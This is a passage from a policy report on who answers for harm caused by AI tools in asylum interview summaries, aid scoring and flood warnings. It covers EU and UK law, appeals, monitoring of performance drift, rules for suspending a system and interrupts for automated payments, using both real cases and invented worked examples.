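4. **Send the essentials first.** The officer checks the finished message and the map of who will receive it, if there is time. Details that don't fit a template, such as space for motor homes, follow in a second message once someone has checked the translation.
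5. **Limit the chatbot.** Each time someone asks about a warning, the chatbot looks it up in the official feed and gives its issuer, area, start and expiry. If the feed is down, the warning has expired or the user's location is unclear, it states that it cannot confirm a current warning, gives an official contact that staff have checked, and adds approved safety advice.

A town with 20 alert templates in 10 languages has 200 texts, few enough for people to check them all before the rainy season. Preparing them in advance is also the safest way to serve speakers of Somali or Dari, because the town then needs no machine translation during a flood. The templates would also remain available if a supplier failed. In April 2025, the US National Weather Service paused its AI translations, citing a lapsed contract.

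## Who answers for a wrong decision, and how people can challenge it

Suppose the state deports the woman whose summary left out the militia commander, and his men kill her. Five parties contributed to the refusal, and each can plausibly argue that someone else should answer for it.

| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for | Its likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the language model | Training, general tests, updates | Weaknesses it knew about and didn't disclose | It never sold the model for asylum cases |
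| Supplier of the summary tool | Instructions to the model, design of the screen | Faults in the product and false claims about accuracy | It built what the contract specified |
| Asylum authority | Whether to use the tool, tests, workload | The decision, and the conditions in which staff make it | A trained person decides every case |
| Caseworker | Her reading of one file, in the time she has | Carelessness | She followed the procedure |
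| Ministry that funds the tool | Money, deadlines, targets | Targets that left no time for checks | It doesn't decide cases |

Suppose also that her country's tool resembles the British one, which Open Rights Group says the Home Office developed with the company Methods Analytics. The supplier didn't link the summary to the transcript, but the authority had agreed to that design. The authority's quality check couldn't fail a summary just for leaving out a fact, but the authority requires caseworkers to read the whole transcript. The ministry wanted faster decisions, but it never told caseworkers to skip any of the transcript. That leaves the caseworker, whose name is on the refusal, to take the blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

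The caseworker has the least power to prevent such errors. Suppose the tool's summaries omit a decisive fact from 10% of 5,000 interviews a year, and caseworkers who rely on the summaries notice a third of these omissions, so about 335 get through. If one caseworker with 500 of those cases works harder and notices half the omissions, she prevents about 8 more errors a year. If the authority gives all caseworkers time to read the transcript first, and they then notice 95% of the omissions, it prevents about 310 more.

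Responsibility should therefore lie mainly with the authority. It should answer to the applicant for the whole decision, because a refugee can't be expected to find out which company wrote the model's instructions. It should then recover what it can from the supplier. The caseworker should answer for not opening a transcript only if her workload left time to read it. In aid organisations, the equivalent responsibility lies with the board. CDAC Network's *SAFE AI Framework* describes boards as ultimately accountable, but adds that neither they nor donors can currently tell whether humanitarian AI is working well.

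### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, and an annex lists many of these by use. The Act doesn't apply to the British government's use of AI in the UK.

| Use | In the high-risk list? |
|---|---|
| Helping officials examine asylum, visa or residence applications, including the reliability of evidence | Yes |
| Assessing the security, health or irregular-migration risk that a person poses | Yes |
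| Lie detectors and similar tools in migration and asylum | Yes |
| Identifying people in migration or border control, except by checking travel documents | Yes |
| Deciding for a public authority who gets essential benefits and services | Yes |
| Classifying emergency calls, dispatching emergency services or setting their priorities | Yes |
| Forecasting a flood and warning the public | Not by name |

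The European Union's (2024) entry on emergencies covers calls, dispatch and the triage of patients. Public hazard warnings are none of these, so on a plain reading they fall outside it. A flood model used for such warnings could become high-risk if the fire service used it to decide which streets get boats first. Another entry covers safety components in critical infrastructure such as the water supply, which might include a model that helps operate a reservoir.

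The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include a section on emergency calls and dispatch, and a warning agency should check the final version. But such guidelines aren't binding, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Leaving public warnings out of the high-risk category is hard to justify, since failing to warn of a flood can kill more people than misdirecting an ambulance. A warning agency would be wise to meet the high-risk requirements even if its system isn't classified as high-risk.

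The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* explains that, under the draft guidelines, having a person make the final decision does not take an asylum authority's AI system out of the high-risk category. But the Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, including those that only perform a "preparatory task" for an assessment. A supplier of interview summaries might claim this exemption, but the claim would be weak if a summary could turn a grant into a refusal. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Omnibus, simplified the registration of exempted systems. Their providers must still write down why they think the exemption applies, and national authorities can ask to see the reasons.

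Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. The agency using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties are sensible, but Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, or require anyone to test them with planted errors. An agency could satisfy much of it on paper with reviewers who miss two thirds of the errors. The Omnibus also weakened the Act's separate rule on staff knowledge of AI. Organisations must now support their staff in learning about AI, but don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

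### When the duties begin

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Omnibus moved the start date for the uses in the table from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, the duties start on 2 August 2028. The European Union says it delayed the duties because the technical standards and the national authorities that should enforce the rules were late.

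Systems already in use when the duties begin are largely exempt until their design changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. An asylum authority that starts using a summary tool in November 2027 and leaves its design alone can use it for more than two and a half years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Germany's dialect software, which probably counts as a tool for judging evidence, could benefit from the same rule.

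Once the duties apply, agencies will have to tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make a decision about them. People will also be able to demand an explanation of the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them. But authorities register asylum and migration systems in a part of the EU database that the public can't see, so a lawyer can't look up which system processed her client's file.

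### Data protection and product liability

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already limits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation may make them only if a law permits it, the person explicitly consents, or a contract requires it. People can demand human intervention and contest the result when the organisation relies on consent or a contract. A law that permits such decisions must include suitable safeguards.

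EU data protection law restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, an office that stops payments to almost every household below a certain score may be breaking the rule even if an official signs each letter. An AI-written interview summary is less clearly a decision, because it recommends no outcome. Britain relaxed its version of the rule in 2025 but kept stricter limits for sensitive data, such as the political and religious beliefs that people describe in asylum interviews.

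The new EU Product Liability Directive will help some victims claim compensation from suppliers. It covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person, or the family of someone who died, has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the supplier was careless. A court can presume the defect or the causal link if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove, and can order a company to disclose evidence.

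These are advantages for a family whose phone gave no warning because of a software fault. But the directive doesn't count information as a product, so a supplier may argue that a wrong forecast is only wrong information, and courts will have to decide when it counts as a defect in the software. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as missed aid payments. It applies to companies that make or sell products, not to governments that use them badly. The Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for harm caused by AI, which would also have covered those who use it, but withdrew the proposal in 2025. Claims against an asylum authority or a civil protection agency therefore still depend mostly on national law.

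### The opinion on Britain's asylum tools

Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), published in March, is a legal opinion on the Home Office's two tools by the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. They don't regard AI in asylum work as unlawful in itself. If caseworkers use the summaries as an aid but properly consider all the source material, they see no problem with the reasoning of the decision. They do see significant legal risks in the way the Home Office uses the tools:

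| Legal ground | The barristers' argument | Does it depend on caseworkers skipping the transcript? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on torture and inhuman treatment | The state must assess the danger rigorously, which is unlikely if AI hides facts and safeguards are missing | Largely |
| Rational decisions | The caseworker must weigh every relevant fact herself. It isn't enough that the software processed it | Yes |
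| Duty of inquiry | The department had to measure errors, bias and effects on decisions, and consider alternatives | No |
| Procedural fairness | Applicants have a right to know that AI is in use and to see its output | No |
| Data protection | Personal data must be accurate, and people must be able to see and correct it | No |
| Equality duty | The department hasn't published its assessment of effects on different groups | No |

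The fairness argument is probably the strongest, because it would hold even if every caseworker read every page. The barristers conclude that the failure to inform applicants is likely to be unlawful. The Home Office had said in a freedom-of-information reply that it didn't tell them because the summary is only an aid, which is its usual defence. This has some merit, since officials don't normally show applicants the notes they make for themselves, and a lawyer can compare the interview record with the refusal letter. But a caseworker who writes notes has paid attention to the interview, while software can leave out the commander without anyone having decided that he was unimportant. The applicant is also best able to spot such an omission.

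The barristers suggest that, instead of summarising the transcript, a tool could label it, for example by listing the paragraphs that mention torture. A caseworker would then have to read those paragraphs in the applicant's own words, as interpreted. This would save less time than a summary but be much easier to defend in court.

The opinion has limits. It isn't a court judgment, a campaign group commissioned it, and it relies on public information. It dates from February, before the summary tool's full rollout. The government could also produce unpublished evidence of testing, which would especially weaken the argument about the duty of inquiry.

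Some later evidence helps the barristers' case. Open Rights Group reports that the Home Office, answering a parliamentary question tabled in April 2026, confirmed that it hadn't followed the government's AI Playbook, a set of rules for departments published in February 2025. In its explanation, the Home Office referred to the pilots, which ended before the Playbook was published, but both full rollouts came afterwards. The barristers think the department probably has no direct legal duty to follow the Playbook as a whole, though a court could use it to judge whether the department acted reasonably. Neither tool appears in the government's public register of algorithms.

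### When a UN agency decides

People usually can't take a UN agency to court for refusing them refugee status or food. UNHCR decides who is a refugee in some countries, and the World Food Programme decides who gets food in many camps. A 1946 convention makes the United Nations immune from every form of legal process unless it waives its immunity. The convention also requires the UN to provide ways of settling private-law disputes, but people have no reliable way to enforce that requirement. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and the epidemic killed nearly 10,000 people. In 2013 the UN refused to consider the victims' claims, and in 2016 a US appeals court upheld its immunity.

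There are good reasons for some immunity. Without it, a government that wanted refugees gone could use its own courts to overturn UNHCR's decisions or obtain its files. But an asylum seeker who loses because of a bad summary needs a remedy just as much, whoever made the decision.

The remaining ways to challenge a decision are mostly internal to the agencies. Someone refused refugee status by UNHCR can appeal to another UNHCR officer, who should not have taken part in the first decision. UNHCR's data-protection policy lets people ask to see and correct their data. Aid agencies run hotlines and complaint desks. Inspectors general investigate fraud and misconduct, but an honest decision based on a faulty AI output is neither, so they may not be the right people to handle it.

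UN aid agencies could partly model a better complaints system on the World Bank's Inspection Panel. People harmed by a Bank-funded project can ask that panel to investigate whether the Bank followed its own policies, although it can't award compensation. The agencies could create a joint panel with outside members, access to AI logs and the power to restore aid or reopen a case. They could accept its decisions without giving up their immunity in national courts.

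### Punishing officials who fail to warn

People can't appeal a flood warning that was never issued, so disputes over disaster warnings usually reach the courts after people have died. This gives officials a reason to protect themselves by warning too often. Two cases show how strong that reason is likely to be.

On 31 March 2009, after months of small earthquakes around the Italian city of L'Aquila, a government commission met to assess the danger. Before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the civil protection department, told a journalist that the tremors were a favourable sign because they were releasing energy. He agreed that people could relax with a glass of wine. Six days later an earthquake killed 309 people. In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. It accepted that some victims had stayed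 indoors because of the reassurance. An appeals court acquitted the scientists in 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, which he didn't have to serve in prison. Italy's highest court upheld that result in 2015.

The case was about unfounded reassurance, though many headlines described the first verdict as punishment for failing to predict an earthquake. An official who says "we can't rule it out, and here is how to prepare" has not given unfounded reassurance.

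On 29 October 2024, Spain's weather agency issued a red warning for heavy rain in Valencia before eight in the morning. The regional government didn't send an alert to phones until 20:11, when water had already flooded several towns. The alert told people to avoid travel but didn't tell them to go upstairs. About 230 people died in the province. In March 2025, an investigating judge in the town of Catarroja named two former regional officials as suspects, Salomé Pradas, who had been responsible for emergencies, and her deputy, Emilio Argüeso. Pradas argued that sending the alert was a matter for technical staff, while regional politicians blamed national agencies for a lack of information. The judge considered it the region's duty to warn the public. Being named as suspects doesn't make the officials guilty, but the case shows how responsibility can become unclear when one body makes the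 forecast and another sends the alert.

A version of the cost-loss rule shows that punishing officials for misses leads to over-warning only when the blame is out of proportion to the harm. If an official expects blame *M* for a miss and *F* for a false alarm, her personal threshold for warning is *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a miss would hurt her 20 times as much as a false alarm, she will want to warn at any probability above about 5%. That would lead to far more needless evacuations than the river town's 40% threshold. But in the example that counted money as well as lives, the right threshold was 2.75%, so she would warn too seldom.

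Some evidence suggests that after the L'Aquila verdict, officials issued warnings to avoid being blamed for staying silent. In January 2013, three months after the first verdict, officials in the Garfagnana area of Tuscany urged people to leave their homes overnight because of a possible earthquake, which never came. Commentators linked the alarm to the verdict, though nobody can know what the officials would otherwise have done. Officials also get blamed for false alarms, which discourages them from issuing warnings. In September 2023, Madrid's authorities told people by phone to stay at home, and many complained when the worst of the storm missed the city.

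A fair rule would judge officials by whether, given what they knew at the time, they followed a threshold and procedure that the public authority had approved beforehand. The river town's duty officer would not be liable for sending no warning at 34%, but the council would have to defend its choice of a 40% threshold. An official who ignored a forecast above the threshold, altered the record or gave assurances that the evidence didn't support could still face a court. This rule would protect officials who make honest mistakes, but it would not excuse Valencia's 20:11 alert if the judge's account is right.

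### When an appeal comes too late

An appeal against a decision about an individual can prevent harm only if it finishes before the harm happens or suspends the decision in the meantime. In these invented cases, both appeals succeed and both come too late:

| Day | Asylum applicant | Family that depends on food aid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | She receives the refusal | The agency stops its food aid |
| 3 | Her lawyer asks for the AI summary | The family asks a hotline why |
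| 10 | | Its stored food runs out |
| 14 | Deadline for an appeal | It files an appeal |
| 21 | The state removes her | The parents are skipping meals |
| 33 | Deadline for the authority to send the summary | |
| 45 | | A panel restores the aid |
| 60 | | The next food distribution takes place |
| 300 | A tribunal allows her appeal | |

The family goes 50 days without its own food supply. Back payments could clear some of its debts but can't undo a small child's malnutrition. If the commander finds the woman on day 40, the tribunal's decision comes too late to help her.

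Applicants can also receive the AI output too late to use it in an appeal. European and British data-protection law normally gives an organisation a month to answer a request for personal data, but an asylum applicant in Britain usually has 14 days to appeal. A right to request the summary therefore does little to help them prepare. The authority should send the summary before it decides, or at the latest with the refusal.

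The European Court of Human Rights requires an appeal to suspend removal automatically where a person has an arguable claim that she faces torture or inhuman treatment. In Britain most asylum appeals suspend removal, but people whose claims the Home Office certifies as clearly unfounded can't appeal before they leave. Under EU asylum rules that took effect in June 2026, applicants who appeal against certain types of refusal can no longer stay automatically for the whole appeal, though they can ask a court to let them stay. An authority should never use these faster routes on the basis of an AI summary, because a summary that omits a threat can make a strong claim look unfounded.

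An aid agency can keep paying a family until someone has reviewed its appeal. Suppose the agency cuts off 1,000 families that each received €40 a month, and 300 appeal. Continuing their aid for 60 days costs €24,000. If 100 of them win, €8,000 of that was owed to them anyway, so the extra cost is €16,000, or €160 for each family wrongly cut off. But continued payment gives every family a reason to appeal. If all 1,000 did, the aid would cost €80,000, which the agency might have to take from other hungry people. If the agency instead did a first check within ten days, before the stored food runs out, paying all 1,000 families until then would cost about €13,000. After that, it would continue aid only for families with a plausible case.

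### The practical minimum

An organisation of any size should have six things in place before an AI system affects anyone's safety:

1. **A named accountable owner.** This person can stop the system without asking the supplier or the funder. The organisation publishes the role and a way to contact it, and names a deputy for nights and holidays.
2. **Logs that can reconstruct a decision.** They record the input, the version of the model, the instructions it received, the output, the threshold, who saw the output and when, and what that person changed. A flood agency also has to log the nights when the system stayed silent.
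3. **Audit rights in the supplier's contract.** The agency can test the system on its own cases, see the logs, publish error rates and give evidence to a court. The supplier has to announce updates in advance and report serious faults within a day.
4. **Notice.** A person learns before an interview or assessment that AI will process what she says, in a language she understands, and what it will be used for. For public warnings, the agency publishes what triggers an alert.
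5. **Access to the output.** The person receives the summary, score or flag about her, with the main reasons, while she can still correct it. Where a written copy could put her in danger, a caseworker shows it to her in private.
6. **An appeal that suspends the harm.** Someone who took no part in the first decision examines the original evidence, not the AI output, and can change the result.

The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which is too short. A British asylum appeal can take longer than that to reach a judge, and a victim may have ten years to bring a product-liability claim. But keeping interview records for years increases the damage a leak could do, so the authority should encrypt them, restrict who can open them and delete them once the last deadline for an appeal or claim has passed.

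An agency can't disclose information that its contract gives it no right to see. Open Rights Group reports that the Home Office refused to give it the sources of the model's training data because they are the proprietary information of the organisations that created them. A small aid organisation may be unable to renegotiate a large company's standard terms, but it can choose another supplier, buy jointly with other agencies, or keep its own copies of every input and output without needing anyone's permission.

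Showing applicants their summaries need not cost much. Suppose an interpreter reads the summary back by phone for £40. An appeal costs about £4,000, according to a newspaper figure that the barristers cite. The calls would pay for themselves if they prevented one appeal in every 100 cases, even without counting the benefit to people whom a corrected summary saves from refoulement. In a call of perhaps 20 minutes, the woman in the example would have noticed that her summary left out the commander.

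## Watching the system in use, and when to suspend it

Suppose an asylum authority uses AI to write 500 interview summaries a week, and 5% contain a serious error. War then breaks out in a nearby country, and within a few months a third of the applicants speak a dialect that the software handles badly. It makes serious errors in 35% of their summaries and still in 5% of everyone else's. The overall error rate is now 15%, although the software hasn't changed and its test results still look excellent.

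### Why performance changes after launch

Suppliers update their models. On 10 September 2025, the European and global flood systems, EFAS and GloFAS, began to use forecasts from ECMWF's AI weather model (Zsoter, Chevallier and colleagues, *AI takes CEMS flood forecasting into a new era*). The change may well improve the flood forecasts, but a town that chose its threshold using the older versions should recheck that threshold. That update had a date and a version number, but a supplier can change a language model without telling anyone. McElhinney and colleagues therefore want contracts to require notice and to let the agency postpone an update until it has assessed the effects.

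Data sources change too. If engineers move a river gauge to a spot where the bed is 30 cm higher, it will show shallower water for the same flow, and the flood forecasts will probably be too low until someone corrects for the move. WMO warns that AI models may do worse in conditions that differ from their training data, and climate change makes such conditions more common. A wildfire can create such conditions on a single river within days, because rain runs off a burned hillside faster.

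Even if the tool stays the same, more errors can get through review as staff come to rely on it. In the earlier example of a tool that gets 10% of its outputs wrong, a fall in the reviewers' catch rate from 70% to 33% raised the share of wrong outputs after review from 4.8% to 8.5%. An authority that monitors only the software would miss the increase.

McElhinney and colleagues list changes that should lead to an immediate reassessment, including a supplier's update, a new displacement crisis and the departure of staff who know the system. Otherwise, they ask for a formal review at least every three months for high-volume or public-facing systems in the two higher risk tiers, with continuous monitoring in between. The monitoring matters more than the review here because errors can build up between reviews. If a system writes 500 summaries a week and the share that are faulty rises from 5%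 to 15%, it will produce 650 more faulty summaries over three months.

### Checking a sample every week

The simplest monitoring plan is for specialists to check a random sample of outputs each week and pause the tool if they find too many errors. If *p* is the error rate and errors are independent, the chance of finding exactly *k* errors in *n* checks is *C*(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), where *C*(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The table shows sums of these chances for three plans, assuming 70 minutes per check, which is enough to read the transcript and compare it with the summary.

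| Plan | Hours of checking in a normal week | Chance of a needless pause each week | Chance of detecting the rise each week | Extra faulty summaries before the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check 20, pause at 4 errors | 23 | 1.6% | 35% | About 140 |
| Check 100, pause at 10 errors | 117 | 2.8% | 94% | About 53 |
| Check 20. At 2 errors, check 80 more and pause at 10 in total | 48 | 1.9% | 80% | About 63 |

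With 20 checks, the authority has an 18% chance of not noticing the problem within four weeks. The third plan is probably the best choice, because it detects a problem almost as fast as checking 100 every week and takes less than half the checking time when nothing is wrong.

With needless pauses in 2% or 3% of weeks, the chance of at least one in a year is 57% under the first plan and 77% under the second. The authority should therefore keep the disruption from a pause small. Caseworkers could go back to using transcripts for a few days while specialists check another 200 summaries. The specialists would expect to find 10 errors at an error rate of 5%, and 30 at a rate of 15%. If the authority resumes using the system only when they find fewer than 18, it will mistake one of these rates for the other about 1% of the time.

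All of this assumes that the specialists notice every error. If they notice only 70%, the second plan's chance of detecting the rise in a given week falls from 94% to 61%. The specialists therefore need more time and better access to the source than ordinary reviewers have.

The same checks are more useful if the authority also records each applicant's language. In a sample of 100 summaries, about 12 of the 33 for speakers of the new dialect would be wrong, compared with 3 of the other 67. The authority could then suspend the tool for that dialect and keep using it for everyone else.

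A flood agency can't count misses this way, because it has too few floods. But it can compare forecast river levels with gauge readings on ordinary days. Daily checks on 100 rivers give it 700 comparisons a week, and a sudden jump in the typical error is good evidence that a sensor or a model has changed. Accurate forecasts on ordinary days still don't show that the model will predict a flood.

### Looking for misses

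On 14 February 2025, Google's system told phone users in São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro that there had been earthquakes off the Brazilian coast. Everyone who received the alert could see that the ground wasn't shaking, and Agência Brasil's *National Observatory sees no sign of earthquake announced by Google* (2025) reported that the national seismic network had no record of one. Details of the same system's far more serious failure in Türkiye took more than two years to become public. People can complain about a false alarm because they have received a message, but a missed warning leaves no message to complain about or review, so an agency has to search for missed warnings itself.

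An agency can check a random sample of the cases that the system didn't flag, but it will find more mistakes among those close to the threshold. Suppose an aid agency turns down 10,000 families. Of the 1,000 who fell just short of the threshold, 15% should have received aid, compared with 1% of the other 9,000. Visiting 200 families at random would reveal about 5 wrongly refused families, while visiting 100 from each group would reveal about 16. The agency must then weight the results by the size of each group, which gives an estimate of 240 wrongly refused families in total. If it multiplied 16 out of 200 by 10,000 instead, it would get 800.

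Affected people often know about misses before anyone else. A complaints line is a weak way to hear from them, because people who got no warning may not know they should have had one. After a flood, the agency could ask ten households in every affected village when the water came in and whether and when they heard a warning. McElhinney and colleagues would treat repeated complaints as a reason to reassess a system even if its measured performance looks normal.

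Checking the system against recorded disasters works best when the records come from sources it doesn't use, such as hospital admissions, insurance claims and calls to the fire service. Outsiders can do this too. SANDRP (2026), an Indian network that follows dams and rivers, compared recent floods in the north-east with the forecasts on the website of the Central Water Commission, the national flood-forecasting body. It found several floods that the commission had neither monitored nor forecast on the site. An agency that counted misses only on the rivers it monitors would leave such floods out.

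### Suspension rules written before launch

McElhinney and colleagues want every organisation that launches a system in either of the higher tiers to decide beforehand what would make it pause or withdraw the system. By the final sign-off, the organisation should also have recorded its thresholds for acceptable performance and how it will respond if the system breaches them. These rules are much easier to agree before launch, because afterwards the people who promoted the tool have a reason to explain away a bad month.

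The rules below are invented, and a real agency would need to work out its own numbers:

| System | Numerical limit | Single event that stops it at once | What stops | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum summaries | 10 errors in 100 checks | A summary contains facts from another person's interview | All new summaries | Caseworkers use transcripts |
| Aid scores | Visits find more than 45 of 400 refused families in extreme need | A data fault lowers the scores of a whole camp | New refusals and cuts | Families keep last month's aid |
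| Flood warnings | Typical error in river level doubles for a week | An alert goes to the wrong town | Automatic sending | An officer checks and sends each alert by another route |

For decisions about individuals, any team leader should be able to stop the system, but only the accountable owner should be able to restart it. A needless stop wastes some hours of work, but an applicant could lose her protection while a team leader waits for a manager. For flood warnings, the duty officer should be able to stop automatic sending, but nobody should turn off the forecasts until the fallback is running.

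If a supplier's update caused the problem, going back to the previous version may be quicker than any other fallback. The agency's contract needs to give it the right to do this. McElhinney and colleagues also advise against resuming full use until someone has independently verified the supplier's repair.

A fallback needs staff in the control room day and night. That is 168 hours a week, so a town needs five full-time officers for a single desk, or six to allow for leave and illness. Few small towns can afford that, but several towns on the same river could share a desk. They should rehearse before the rainy season by cutting the tool's feed to the control room at an hour the staff don't expect and timing how long the staff take to issue a test warning. Someone outside the room should keep watching the feed in case a real flood comes.

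Staff with the right skills may do better than the tool they replace. The Eos article *Keeping Humans in the Loop Improves Flood Forecasting* describes a study by Tran and colleagues that compared machine-learning models with the flood-forecasting centre for California and Nevada. The centre's forecasters, working with traditional models, were better at detecting floods because they could recognise model errors and allow for poor data. This was only one centre, and its staff were experienced, so a town that has let its forecasters go won't get the same result by calling them back in an emergency.

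### Switching off a warning system in flood season

Suppose a valley expects six floods in its 120-day rainy season and one in the rest of the year, and its warning tool catches 80% of them. If the agency turns the tool off for ten days with no fallback, it would lose an average of 0.4 flood warnings in the rainy season, compared with 0.03 in the dry season. Planned updates and repairs therefore belong in the dry season.

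When a fault appears during the rains, the agency should compare the faulty tool with the fallback, not with the tool's earlier performance. Suppose a moved gauge cuts the tool's detection rate from 80% to 55%. If forecasters and volunteers would catch only 40% of floods by themselves, switching to them would make people less safe. Even if they would catch 60%, using them alongside the tool would catch at least that many. Stopping the forecasts makes sense only if they distract the staff or have become too inaccurate to be informative. If the tool raises a false alarm every night, the agency can disconnect it from the siren but let it keep waking the officer.

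India had an unplanned version of this problem in 2026. Counterview's *Flood alerts go missing as CWC website crashes at start of monsoon* (2026) reports that the Central Water Commission's main flood-forecast website was inaccessible for more than a week while flash floods hit the north-east. By 11 June it was working again, but slowly. The South Asia Network on Dams, Rivers and People (SANDRP) had asked what caused the failure and what alternative was in place, and had received no answer. The commission has two other forecast websites, but users who found the main page blank needed to know where else to look. The outage can't explain the lack of forecasts for floods that the commission wasn't monitoring.

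### Three systems that were switched off

In January 2025, Los Angeles County suspended a warning system while fires were still burning. An evacuation warning for the Kenneth Fire had gone by mistake to nearly 10 million people, and more false alerts followed, according to *Bay Area experts weigh in on emergency alert mishap investigation* (Martinez, 2025). The day after the Kenneth Fire warning, the county moved all its local alerts to the state emergency office's system (Los Angeles County, 2025). The switch was to last until the county had assurances that the fault would not recur. This was a good suspension because the county replaced only the faulty link and could keep warning people during the fires. The county could switch so quickly because the state already had a working system and agreed to share it.

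Crosnoe (2025) reports that the county's emergency director begged residents not to turn off alerts on their phones. Anyone who did so suspended the system for themselves, and the county could not turn it back on.

Firehouse's *Did L.A. County's New Emergency Alert System Hurt Response?* reports that during the same fires, parts of Altadena east of Lake Avenue got several evacuation orders, while areas to the west got none until nearly 3:30 a.m. The avenue was a boundary between many of the alert zones. Changing the system that sends messages would not have fixed this delay, because someone first has to decide which zones to evacuate. Going back to hand-drawn areas might not help either. Los Angeles County told Congress that the old method was slow and prone to errors.

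Google switched off its earthquake alerts in Brazil after a false alarm in February 2025 (9to5Google, *Google disables Android Earthquake Alerts System in Brazil following false alarm*). This probably did little harm, because strong earthquakes are rare there. Switching off the alerts in Venezuela would have left people without the warnings they received in June 2026.

In August 2020 the Home Office stopped using software that sorted British visa applications by risk, partly by nationality. Campaigners had challenged it in court as discriminatory. The department promised a redesign but did not accept the allegations. The tool wasn't used for asylum claims, but the case shows that a lawsuit can end a system's use when internal monitoring has not.

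Public accounts of aid organisations withdrawing AI tools because of errors are much harder to find. This may be because few tools have failed badly, or because organisations that never check for missed cases have little reason to withdraw a tool.

### Systems that act by themselves

Some systems carry out a series of actions without a person approving each one. Suppose a flood forecast crosses an agreed trigger, and software then selects families from a list, sends them cash and orders tents. McElhinney and colleagues set four extra conditions for such a system:

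1. **Limits.** The organisation defines what the software may do alone and what needs a person's permission. Here it might send up to €50 to each family on an approved list, but not add families, raise the amount or change the trigger.
2. **A log.** Staff can review every action afterwards. The software should have no means of editing the log.
3. **A tested interrupt.** Someone can reliably stop it, and has tried. The test should include stopping halfway through a batch of payments, to find out whether some families get paid twice when it restarts.
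4. **Assigned responsibility.** Before launch, a named person takes responsibility for each automated step.

The interrupt should cut the software's access to the payment account directly, because a stop command that the software itself has to carry out may fail just when something else has gone wrong. Nobody can intervene in time for earthquake alerts, so safety there has to depend mainly on the limits placed on the system.

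McElhinney and colleagues want staff to review the action log every month. An action outside the limits, a gap in the log or an interrupt that fails its test should lead to an immediate reassessment. An agency would be wise to stop the system immediately if any of these occurs.

### After an error

Suppose a lawyer discovers that a summary left out a threat to her client, who speaks the new dialect. Under the SAFE AI procedure, the staff member who hears of it logs it straight away, without waiting for proof, and the accountable owner must know within 24 hours. Before investigating, the owner protects the people at risk by halting the client's removal and removals in similar cases.

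If the problem began three weeks ago, the authority has produced about 500 summaries for speakers of the dialect and, at a refusal rate of 62%, has refused about 310 of those applicants. Checking all their transcripts would take about 360 hours, a modest amount of work to find anyone else whom the authority might wrongly send back.

The investigation should establish what the software did, what the staff did and why earlier checks didn't find the fault. McElhinney and colleagues require an independent reviewer for incidents of at least medium severity in the higher tiers. Their May 2025 estimate for a thorough outside assessment of a system is £100,000 to £150,000, more than most aid organisations could afford. Staff from another agency could review a single incident for much less.

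Organisations should also log near misses, meaning errors that someone caught before they did harm. If reviewers catch 70% of errors, there are more than twice as many near misses as errors that get through, so staff may be able to spot a pattern sooner by using the log. Staff will report their own near misses only if it is safe to do so. In US aviation, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, and aid agencies could adopt a similar rule.

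The authority needs to notify the people harmed before the investigation ends, because their appeal deadlines may be short. The notice should state what went wrong in their case, what the authority has done about it and how to reopen the decision. It should be written in a language they understand and delivered in a way that doesn't endanger them. If the authority later withdraws the tool, it also has to find the tool's old summaries in its files and mark them as unreliable, or a caseworker may use one years later.
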